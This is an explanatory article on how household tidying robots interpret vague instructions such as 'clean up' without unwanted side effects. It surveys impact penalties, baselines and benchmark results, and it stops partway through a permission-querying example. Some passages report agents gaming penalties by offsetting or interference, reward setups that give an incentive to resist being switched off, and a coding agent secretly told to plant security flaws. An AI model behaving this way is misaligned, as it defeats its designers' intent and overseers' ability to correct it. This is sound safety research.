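# How a home robot should resolve vague tidying instructions without unwanted side effects

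## What the robot has to decide when told to clean up

Tidying robots pick up, move, wipe and throw away objects in a home at a person's request. The request is often as short as "clean up", which does not specify the objects or the finished state, so the robot's software has to decide which objects to touch and what to do with each one. Research on this decision comes from robotics, the study of how people instruct machines, and AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm their designers did not intend. In this research, a side effect is a change to the home that the person did not request, and it is unwanted if the person would object to it.

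### One desk, five objects

A desk holds a half-eaten banana, an unopened can of drink, a finished Lego car, a till receipt and a mug with some coffee left in it. (The banana, can and car come from *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a study of tidying choices.) The owner says "clean up" and leaves the room. The robot can do one of five things with each object.

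| Object | Leave | Move | Clean | Discard | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-eaten banana | It browns and smells | To a plate or the fridge | Wipe the desk under it | Right if the owner has finished | "Are you still eating this?" |
| Unopened can | Harmless | To the fridge | Little to clean | Wastes a full drink | Hardly worth a question |
| Lego car | Right if it is on display | To a shelf, at some risk of breakage | Dust it, at the same risk | Destroys hours of work | "Does this stay here?" |
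| Till receipt | One scrap of clutter | To a tray for papers | Nothing to clean | Right for litter, a loss if the owner wants a refund | "Do you need this?" |
| Mug with coffee | The coffee goes cold | To the kitchen | Pour out the coffee and wash the mug | Loses a good mug | "Have you finished?" |

Leaving an object alone is a decision like the others, and researchers who count it as an outcome call it abstention.

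Some mistakes on this desk are much worse than others. If the robot leaves a worthless receipt, the owner can bin it later in a moment. But if it bins a receipt the owner needs, and the rubbish goes out that evening, nobody can get it back. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for such cases, which is to multiply the harm of each possible error by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total.

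Suppose, for example, that leaving a piece of rubbish carries a penalty of 1, throwing away a wanted receipt carries a penalty of 99, and correct choices carry none. If p is the probability that the receipt is rubbish, the average penalty is p for leaving it and 99 × (1 − p) for discarding it. The two are equal at p = 0.99, so under the rule the robot should discard the receipt only if p is higher than that. A robot that is 95% sure the receipt is rubbish should leave it, even though throwing such receipts away would be right 19 times in 20.

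The robot can also ask the owner, which adds another option to the calculation. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked this out for LookOut, a program that offered to make calendar appointments from the e-mail a user was reading. LookOut did nothing when the user probably did not want an appointment, acted when the user very probably did, and asked in between. If a question about the receipt causes the owner half a unit of annoyance and always gets a true answer, the robot should leave the receipt when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and about 0.995, and discard the receipt only above that. Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds shift with the user's attention. If the owner is on the phone and an interruption causes a full unit of annoyance, asking is never better than leaving the receipt alone.

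Moving the receipt to a tray may be better than all of these because it is reversible, meaning the owner can easily undo it. If using the tray causes 0.2 units of bother whether or not the receipt matters, it is always better than asking, which causes 0.5 units, and discarding is better only when p exceeds about 0.998. Horvitz similarly recommends that software facing uncertainty prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. This approach works less well for the Lego car, which may lose a wheel on the way to the shelf.

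Two of the inputs are hard to get. The 99 depends on the owner, and someone who never returns anything to a shop would put it near zero. The p also has to match how often the robot is right, which researchers call calibrated confidence. If a robot reports 99.9% but is right 95% of the time, one in every twenty receipts it throws away will be one the owner wanted.

### Vague, ambiguous, uncertain

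A robot can be unsure what to do for different reasons. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that robotics papers use these three terms inconsistently, and propose distinguishing them.

An instruction is vague when its key word has no sharp boundary. For example, "Clean this table thoroughly" leaves open how clean the table must be. "Clean up" is vague in the same way. The robot has to decide whether a mug with two mouthfuls of cold coffee counts as mess, and whether the pale ring underneath it does. The owner may never have decided either question.

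An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that lead to different actions, such as "pick up the apple" when there are several apples on the table. On the desk, "put the car away" would be ambiguous if there were a toy police car next to the Lego one.

Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a person tells the robot to fetch a toy car from under a table, but the robot cannot see whether the car is there. Similarly, a robot that sees a mug from the side cannot tell whether it contains coffee.

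Uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. The robot can move its camera over the mug to see what is inside, or ask a short question ("the Lego one?") to learn which car the user means. Neither step establishes how orderly a room must be to count as tidy. For that the robot needs a standard, which varies from one household to the next. Sun and colleagues observe that KnowNo, a 2023 method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, deals with ambiguity and uncertainty but overlooks vagueness. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs in real homes.

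The receipt also doesn't quite fit their scheme. The robot may see it perfectly, including the date and price, and still not know whether the owner wants it. This counts as uncertainty under their definitions, but a better view wouldn't remove it, because the missing fact is about the owner. Much of the difficulty of tidying comes from this kind of uncertainty.

### The vase

The best-known statement of the side-effect problem, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), also features a cleaning robot, one that works in an office. The paper then describes a simpler task, in which the robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

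The robot can break the vase while working correctly. Suppose its objective gives 100 points for delivering the box and subtracts 1 for every second spent. The straight path takes 20 seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 80. The path around takes 22 seconds, for a score of 78. Neither score accounts for the vase. Leaving something out of an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice it for the smallest advantage elsewhere, here two seconds. Similarly, if the objective scored the desk by its area of bare surface, the robot would get the top score by sweeping all five objects into the bin.

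Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer who penalizes the robot for breaking a vase may not be able to list everything else it could disrupt, such as the electrical sockets and the walls. They say the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also favor caution in general because people have already arranged their rooms more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

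That reason is weaker on a messy desk, where the owner has just asked for change. In the box task, one object should move and everything else should stay as it was, but "clean up" doesn't specify what should change. Binning the receipt could be part of the job or a side effect, depending on what the owner meant, so the robot can't rely on keeping its impact small. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray sweet wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray mobile phone. They add that asking people whether they have lost anything can serve as a check, though perhaps only an infrequent one.

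### States, rewards and the models that plan

Researchers usually write the vase problem as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the five objects are and how much coffee the mug holds. An action, such as lifting the mug, leads to a new state, and the probability of each possible new state depends only on the present state and the action. A reward is a number attached to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In reinforcement learning, a system finds a good policy by trial and error.

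Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into two parts:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

Here s is the state, R_task covers the job, and R_env covers how the robot should treat the room whatever the job is. In the vase example, the designer wrote R_task and left R_env at zero. R_env is harder to write because it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. Formal penalties for changing too much are an attempt to approximate it.

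A real robot never has complete information about its surroundings. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a camera image may show an object's shape but not its weight or how well it grips the table. They also note that a failed attempt can damage the object or leave the robot in a situation where its original plan no longer works.

Since about 2022, large pretrained models have done much of this deciding. A language model takes in text and produces text, so given a list of objects and a list of skills, it can write a plan ("put the can in the fridge, leave the car"). A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can plan from a photograph of the desk. A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers build one by training a vision-language model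 further on robot data until it produces actions alongside text or in place of it. In many systems, a vision-language model chooses the next step and a separate action model carries it out.

If the robot writes out a plan first, a person or another program can catch "discard the receipt" before the arm moves, which isn't possible with a single network that goes straight from image to movement. Kadam and Parsa also report that most vision-language-action models use only the current view, with no memory of earlier ones. Such a model could not put the car back where it had stood.

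*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a current version of the vase test, shows that a model can recognize a hazard and still fail to avoid it. The test uses 91 simulated household scenes in which an instruction cannot be carried out safely, such as "close the microwave" with a cat in the path of the door. When asked whether the instruction was risky, ten of twelve vision-language models correctly identified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes, and across all twelve, 37.4% of episodes ended in harm. Most of the instructions had been reworded to hide or excuse the danger, but the harm rate was almost the same with the original wording, at 37.5%.

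When no living being was at risk, as with a vase or a lit burner, the models didn't mention the hazard in their comments in 70.0% of the harmful episodes, compared with 15–17% when a baby or a kitten was at risk. The models wrote these comments after choosing their actions, so the comments are an imperfect record of what influenced the choice. Refusal was the only safe response in every hazardous scene, so the test provides little evidence about the more common case in which the robot could do the job by going around the vase.

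Chang and colleagues ran eight vision-language-action models in the same scenes. The models almost never refrained from acting, and they did little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. After the researchers trained one model, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

Tests like this take place in simulated homes, where a program can open a drawer or drop a cup thousands of times without damaging anything real. Established simulators include AI2-THOR, Habitat and BEHAVIOR-1K. The software tracks the position of every object, so it can score an episode automatically. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores both the final outcome and the actions along the way in 20 tasks, such as answering a smoke alarm that may be false. The best of six models scored 61.9%. The models did something prohibited more than twice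 as often as they failed to do something required, and a typical error was switching off the stove before looking at it. A smoke alarm creates more pressure to act than a messy desk does, but doing too much is the tendency a tidying robot most needs to avoid.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove mathematically that a rule avoids certain side effects, provided the home and the owner fit the proof's assumptions. They can check those assumptions through interviews and home studies, which record what people object to and why. However, many of the people interviewed have never lived with such a robot and may turn out to be more or less tolerant than they expect.

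Researchers can use recorded arrangements, photographs and written scenes to give many people and many models the same choice and compare their answers. These tests involve no physical action, so they measure only judgement, not what happens when a robot starts moving objects.

Simulated homes add consequences, but only those the software can represent. Chang and colleagues dropped hygiene from their list of hazards because their simulator cannot show dirt on a surface, which is a serious gap for anyone studying cleaning. Tests may also include details that a real owner would leave unstated. The room-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) rightly scores whether objects already in their places stay undisturbed, but it also gives the robot a stored household memory of where belongings go and how to sort the waste.

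Trials with physical robots involve real objects and real mistakes, but they are usually small. In one episode from *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot found a desk unoccupied, threw away an empty juice bottle, left the laptop and power bank in place, and notified the user before and after. The episode shows that a robot can make these distinctions on a real desk, but measuring how often such a robot throws away something its owner wanted would take hundreds more episodes.

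## Mathematical penalties for changing too much

One remedy for the vase problem is a single general penalty for change, so that breaking the vase costs points even though the designer never mentioned vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot this total reward at every step:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(s_new; b)

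Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s_new is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state of the home that s_new is compared with. The deviation d is larger the more s_new differs from b, and the weight β converts d into points. Lindner and colleagues note that most published proposals fit this form, though many use λ for the weight.

The robot loses two points if it walks around the vase. With the penalty in place, it will take this longer path if β times the deviation for a broken vase is more than two. The designer no longer has to list vases, sockets and walls, but must choose a measure of deviation, a baseline and a weight.

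### Measuring what a change takes away

The simplest deviation is a count of the objects that have moved. It gives the same penalty for a receipt in a drawer and a receipt in a rubbish lorry, since in both cases one object has left the desk. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which states of the room the robot could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest value of E[γ^N] that any policy achieves

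where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount, a number no greater than 1 that makes distant states count for less. If the robot can never reach y, then R is 0. If γ is 1, then R is the probability of getting there at all. Relative reachability is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state y. Each term is the reachability of y that the robot has lost by being in s when it could have been in b. The "max" sets any gain to zero, so d is the average loss.

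This example uses two objects on the desk, the receipt and the half-eaten banana. Each can be on the desk, in a drawer or thrown away, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. Both start on the desk. The robot can move either object between the desk and the drawer or throw it away, but cannot retrieve anything it has thrown away. In this example, γ = 1.

At the start, the robot can reach all nine states. With the receipt in the drawer, it can still reach all nine, because it can take the receipt out again, so the penalty is zero. With the receipt gone, it can reach only three (banana on the desk, in the drawer or gone). It has lost six of the nine states, so the penalty is about 0.67. Discounting with γ at 0.99 and one step per move changes the penalties only slightly, to about 0.003 for the drawer and about 0.66 for the bin.

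Throwing away the banana also loses six of the nine states. The penalty is therefore lower for the drawer than for the bin for both objects, and a robot that followed it strictly would put a rotting banana in the drawer with the receipt. The formula has no term for what an object is worth, so a sweet wrapper and a letter from a dead parent get the same penalty if each has the same three possible places.

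*Conservative Agency* replaces states with goals. In this paper, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation, in which the designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, R_1 to R_n, that have nothing to do with the present job. The robot never pursues them. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

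R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted total of reward i that the robot could collect if it took action a in state s and then acted to maximize reward i. ∅ means doing nothing, R is the task reward, and λ is the weight. The scale is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all i, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra rewards.

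The extra rewards can be random. Suppose each one assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each of the nine states, and the time the robot spends moving things doesn't reduce its reward. The robot can then always get the highest number among the states it can reach. Throwing something away leaves only three reachable states, which lowers the average reward the robot could get from 0.90 (the average highest of nine such numbers) to 0.75 (the average highest of three).

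| Result, from both objects on the desk | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Average best random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt in drawer | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Receipt gone | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Banana gone | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Both gone | 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in what the robot could achieve as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a robot that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would give it no reason to accept being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes. If the robot clears boxes from in front of a cupboard, it can do many new things, and each of them adds to the penalty.

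The future-tasks method starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want something else done in the same room later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a bonus in place of a penalty:

bonus(s, b) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s, b)

V_i(s, b) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b))]

Each future task i is to bring the room into one particular state, and F(i) is the task's probability, which the paper sets equal for all states. N_i(s) is the number of steps the task takes from s, and N_i(b) is the number from the baseline. D(s) is 1 when the present job ends and 1 − γ before that. Because V_i uses the larger of the two step counts, the robot gets no credit for a future task that would have been impossible anyway. In the nine-state example, with γ close to 1, nearly the full bonus remains after a move to the drawer,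 and about a third remains after a move to the bin. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when nothing happens by chance, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it also fails to account for value.

### What to compare the room with

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the room as the robot found it, which works if only the robot changes the room. That is rarely true of a home. Suppose the owner comes back and eats the banana. The robot can no longer reach the six states that include a banana, and it is penalized for them at every later step. It could have avoided this penalty by taking the banana away first, which researchers call interference. Under a cruder penalty that counts moved objects, the robot would also interfere by clearing away the plates that a resident had just laid for dinner.

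The inaction baseline is the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The owner would have eaten the banana anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for that. But suppose the robot gets a one-off reward for clearing the desk. The desk would still be a mess if the robot had done nothing, so it is penalized a little at every step while the desk stays clear. The robot does best by collecting the reward and then putting the mess back, which researchers call offsetting. Turner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a robot rescues a vase that someone discarded by mistake, collects its reward and then disposes of the vase. Relative reachability with γ at 1 avoids the messy-desk version, because it doesn't penalize moving things into a drawer, so the robot has nothing to offset.

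Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that step, starting from the room's current state. Once the robot has cleared the desk, the clear desk is part of the baseline. The robot is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it.

This comparison can miss slow damage. If the robot leaves the fridge door ajar, the milk is still cold one step later. By the time the milk goes sour, it would do so even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the robot receives no penalty. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a prediction of how the room will develop if the robot takes the action and then stops. The penalty compares this with a prediction in which the robot doesn't take the action.

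Rollouts catch some delayed damage but not all. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then shuts the door, and once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to shut it. Under the inaction baseline, the robot would have a reason to shut the door, so the paper recommends returning to that baseline despite offsetting.

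Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step that was only a means to the job, such as by shutting the door, which a good robot should do, from undoing the job's result by putting the mess back. None of the three baselines makes this distinction. One way to retain the inaction baseline is to keep rewarding the robot for as long as the desk stays clear. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real harm, and that it gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. This approach is also poorly suited to jobs that have no finished state, such as keeping a family kitchen tidy.

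Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, that reversing a recent change is often harmless, but reversing an old one can do damage because people have come to rely on it. If the robot moved all receipts to a tray in March and the owner has looked for them there ever since, putting them back on the desk in June is a new disruption.

### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper compares combinations of baseline and deviation measure in worlds that each expose one fault. The paper averages 20 runs for each combination, and in each run a learning program practiced for 10,000 episodes. A score of 1 means the best possible behavior, and 0 means behavior that shows the fault.

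One world is a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a belt toward a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal just as fast with or without taking the dish. With the starting-state baseline, the robot took the customer's food and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. In another world, the robot earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the robot scored 0 because it lifted the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot did well under every measure.

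A box world tests whether a measure responds to the size of the damage. The quickest route pushes a box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. The robot cannot restore the exact starting state after either push. A penalty based only on whether the baseline is still reachable is therefore at its maximum for both, and it scored 0 with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

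Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, using 30 random extra rewards and a penalty weight of 0.67. The full method, which used the stepwise inaction baseline and a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, passed all five. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet it should have left alone, and with the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. In one world, as few as five random rewards were enough, which supports the idea that damage tends to hurt many goals at once.

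The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues compares the future-tasks bonus with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, collecting a coin is irreversible, so the robot lost the simpler bonus whatever else it did. It then pushed both boxes where it could not recover them, as it did with no bonus. The exact future-tasks method caused no side effects in this puzzle, and with a baseline it also left the sushi alone, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximation with a small neural network could handle the larger puzzle, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when there was no bonus.

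In both of their papers, Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight separately for each world. In 2018 they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. This is a fair way to find out what a penalty can do at its best, but it wouldn't work in a home, where no such measure exists.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a much larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. A robot moves around the grid adding and removing living cells. In one kind of task, it has to remove red cells and leave nearby green patterns alone, although damaging them doesn't affect its reward. This is a reasonable simplification of clearing rubbish from among belongings. The green patterns are fragile, and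 the robot can destroy one just by walking through it.

The side-effect score is an earth-mover distance, roughly how much shifting it would take to turn the final arrangement into the one that would have existed without the robot. Wainwright and Eckersley trained robots with a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each kind. Some levels also contained spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. The table gives the results for the removal task as fractions of the maximum possible.

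| Weight λ | Red removed, still levels | Green damage, still levels | Red removed, with spawners | Green damage, with spawners | Yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On still levels, the penalty made the robot somewhat safer with a modest loss of performance. On levels with spawners, it made the damage worse. The background level of yellow disturbance is about 0.1, but at λ = 0.5 it rose to 0.91 because the robot was destroying new yellow cells to return the grid to its starting state. This is interference again, this time in an environment that nobody had designed to provoke it. At λ = 1.5, the robot did almost nothing. In a separate task where the robot only had to walk to an exit, a penalty weight of 0.1 cut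 its success rate from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with just one extra reward. The robot first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a small network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which became the extra reward. The robot then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty.

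The results varied a lot by task. In the easiest building task, the penalty cut side effects to 27.8% of an ordinary robot's level. With more green cells, it cut them only to 63%, and the robot also earned less reward. With spawners, where the starting-state penalty usually left the robot with no reward, side effects fell to 39% and reward rose to 111%. But in the removal task, the one most like tidying, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the damage. The simple starting-state penalty prevented much more, though the robot earned less reward.

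These figures also depend on the setup. When the researchers reran the default settings on the easiest building task, side effects were just over half those of the ordinary robot. The robots in the main comparison practiced and were tested on the same eight levels, and side effects tended to rise with more levels.

### From a grid to a furnished room

A bedroom with 30 loose objects, each with only three possible places, has about 200 trillion joint states. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of these states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. That leaves open who picks the sample and whether any state in it would include the lost receipt.

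Random goals are a poor measure of loss when there are many possible states. On the full desk, five objects with three possible places each give 243 states. Throwing one object away leaves 81, but the average best random reward falls only from 0.996 to 0.988, because another remaining state nearly always scores almost as well. The loss would show clearly under a goal that includes the receipt, but someone would have to know that receipts matter to choose that goal.

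The simulated robots, unlike real ones, also saw the cells around them without error, and many of the gridworld experiments used a perfect model of what would happen if the robot did nothing. Naiff and Goel stress that a real robot has to use its own imperfect model to compute both this do-nothing baseline and the deviation from it. If its model stores the receipt only as "paper", and other paper remains on the desk, the penalty for throwing the receipt away could be close to zero.

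SafeLife's worlds have no owner either. Every green cell counts the same and every disturbance of one is bad, so a robot scores best by leaving all green cells alone. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about which belongings a robot should be free to disturb. They do provide good evidence about baselines, whose faults appeared in both small and large worlds.

### Tidying is itself change

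The main objection to using these penalties on a tidying robot is that tidying means changing things. For the same reason, Amodei and colleagues' general case for caution is weaker when the robot is tidying a messy desk.

Krakovna and colleagues answer that a penalty, unlike a prohibition, can be outweighed by the task reward. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would stop it. With a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the little time saved by walking into a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works for omelettes because the recipe calls for broken eggs. It also works for the banana if the task reward includes points for getting rid of the banana and none for getting rid of the receipt. Getting rid of either carries the same penalty, so only the task reward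 can distinguish them, and the instruction "clean up" doesn't specify which one to reward.

Another approach is to count only the changes that were not requested. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith describe a room as a list of true statements and define a side effect as any change the plan makes to that list that the goal did not ask for. They also separate necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, from discretionary ones.

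If the goal is "the desk is clear", then "the receipt is on the desk" must become false, so that side effect is necessary. Where the receipt ends up is discretionary. Putting it in the drawer makes "the receipt is in the drawer" true, and throwing it away makes "the receipt is in the bin" true. Each plan has two side effects, so a robot that only minimizes the number of side effects has no reason to prefer the drawer. Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge that a plain count doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and suggest giving some statements more weight than others.

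Klassen and McIlraith's more useful idea for a home is to measure how a plan affects other people. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure only what the robot could do later, so a robot that puts the receipt on a high shelf loses nothing by either measure, even if the owner can't reach the shelf. Klassen and McIlraith give the robot a list of people, such as roommates sharing a kitchen, and the goals each might have, then look for the plan that leaves as many of those goals achievable as possible. If the owner is listed as possibly wanting a refund and nobody is listed as wanting the banana, the robot can throw out the banana and keep the receipt.

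The paper also considers the plan a person would follow. If the owner intends to pick the receipt up from the desk on the way out, moving it to a drawer ruins that plan, although the refund is still possible. Relative reachability with γ at 1 assigns no penalty for this harm. The paper is preliminary work on formal definitions and methods of computing plans, and its examples don't show how a robot would obtain the list.

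Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum. In the nine-state example, suppose all the weight is split equally among the three states in which the banana is gone. Binning the banana then carries no penalty, while binning the receipt still carries a penalty of two-thirds. The formula handles the desk correctly once the weights are right. The remaining difficulty is finding those weights, and asking permission and learning from the state of the room can help with that.

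Lindner and colleagues give the clearest argument that no setting of the overall weight can do this job. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the penalty is lower for the toxic reaction. Raising the weight eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows the toxic release. A tidying robot penalized for each object it removes would likewise throw out one passport before ten flyers.

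Naiff and Goel agree that a measure of impact has to depend on what people care about, but argue that this measure may be easier to learn than everything people value. People who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is big. A robot can also err on the safe side by treating a change as big if anyone in the household would. With two flatmates, it would use the higher of their two ratings for each object. The argument is plausible, but they report no experiment, and if one flatmate wants to keep every magazine, the cautious rule would make the robot reluctant to throw any away.

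Lindner and colleagues propose another use of the penalty, in which a high value prompts the system to ask a person. This doesn't require the penalty to identify rubbish. On the desk, the robot would put the receipt in the drawer without asking, but would ask before binning either object. It would ask one unnecessary question, about the banana, and lose nothing irreplaceable. This use seems to suit a tidying robot better than any other in this literature, because these penalties detect whether an action is hard to undo much better than whether it is wrong.

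### Choosing the weight

Even with a sensible measure and baseline, the weight β is hard to set. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for binning the banana and 1 point for getting the receipt off the desk, whether it goes in the bin or the drawer, but loses 0.1 points for the extra effort of using the drawer. Suppose also that the penalty uses relative reachability with γ = 1, and that each penalty is counted once. The penalty for binning the banana is β × 2/3, so the robot does it only if β is below 1.5. Binning the receipt as well adds a penalty of β × 2/9, which must exceed 0.1 for the robot to choose the drawer, so β must be above 0.45. Any weight between 0.45 and 1.5 gives the right result.

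If there are two more pieces of rubbish, each worth 1 point in the bin and each with the same three possible places, binning all three pieces earns 3 points and incurs a penalty of β × 26/27. The robot will therefore bin them all only if β is below about 3.1. After that, so few states remain that binning the receipt adds only β × 2/81 to the penalty, so β must be above 4.05 to protect the receipt. No value of β meets both conditions, so the robot either leaves the rubbish or throws out the receipt with it.

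The usual advice is to start with a penalty weight so high that the robot does nothing and lower it until the robot becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in steps may jump from a useless robot to a harmful one. Naiff and Goel add that some damage appears late, so the designer may believe an unsafe weight is safe.

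Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use. Their system builds on attainable utility preservation, but in place of extra rewards it uses a panel of overseers, which can be small AI models or any other scoring rules. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action the weight changes as follows:

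λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (loss(t) − α)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a wrongly discarded object raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one mistake. Overman and Bayati prove that, whatever situations arise, the average loss can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks toward zero as actions accumulate. The proof requires that the default never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

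Tests of the method used software repairs and text-based games, not homes. In 300 repairs by a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to plant a security flaw, the penalty with a 10% target reduced the share of flawed repairs from 55.0% to 9.7%. It also reduced the share of problems solved from 29.0% to 15.3%. In one game, the same target reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%.

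The method would remove much of the guesswork in choosing the weight in a home, where leaving an object alone is usually a safe default. But it depends on feedback, and an owner may not notice a missing receipt for weeks. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when feedback is delayed for a limited time, but if the owner never notices or never reports the loss, the robot learns to be bolder. The guarantee also covers only the average. A robot that makes 20 decisions a week with a 5% target could throw away one wanted object every week and still meet the target. Overman and Bayati say that the method is a poor fit for very rare disasters and recommend separate checks on individual actions to catch them.

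## Formal methods for learning what the robot may change

Penalties for change fail in the desk example because they don't account for what the owner wants, which is to keep the receipt and get rid of the banana. A robot can learn this by asking permission, by working out what people have taken care not to disturb, or by collecting approvals and corrections while it works. The owner can also rearrange the room beforehand so the robot has less to learn.

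### Asking permission first

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a room by its features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. Features the robot knows it may change are free, features it knows it must not change are locked, and all others are unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the person says otherwise. It may therefore change only free features and, unlike a penalty for side effects, this restriction holds however large the reward for breaking it.

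In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It knows that it may change its own location and the switch, but not whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the closed doors. Four routes are worth considering. Their order of speed comes from the paper, but the times are illustrative.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Time |
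|---|---|---|
| Straight over the carpet | Carpet | 10 s |
| Through the open door, pushing box 1 aside | Box 1, door 2 | 14 s |
| Through the open door, pushing box 2 aside | Box 2, door 2 | 16 s |
| Through the open door, around all the boxes | Door 2 | 20 s |

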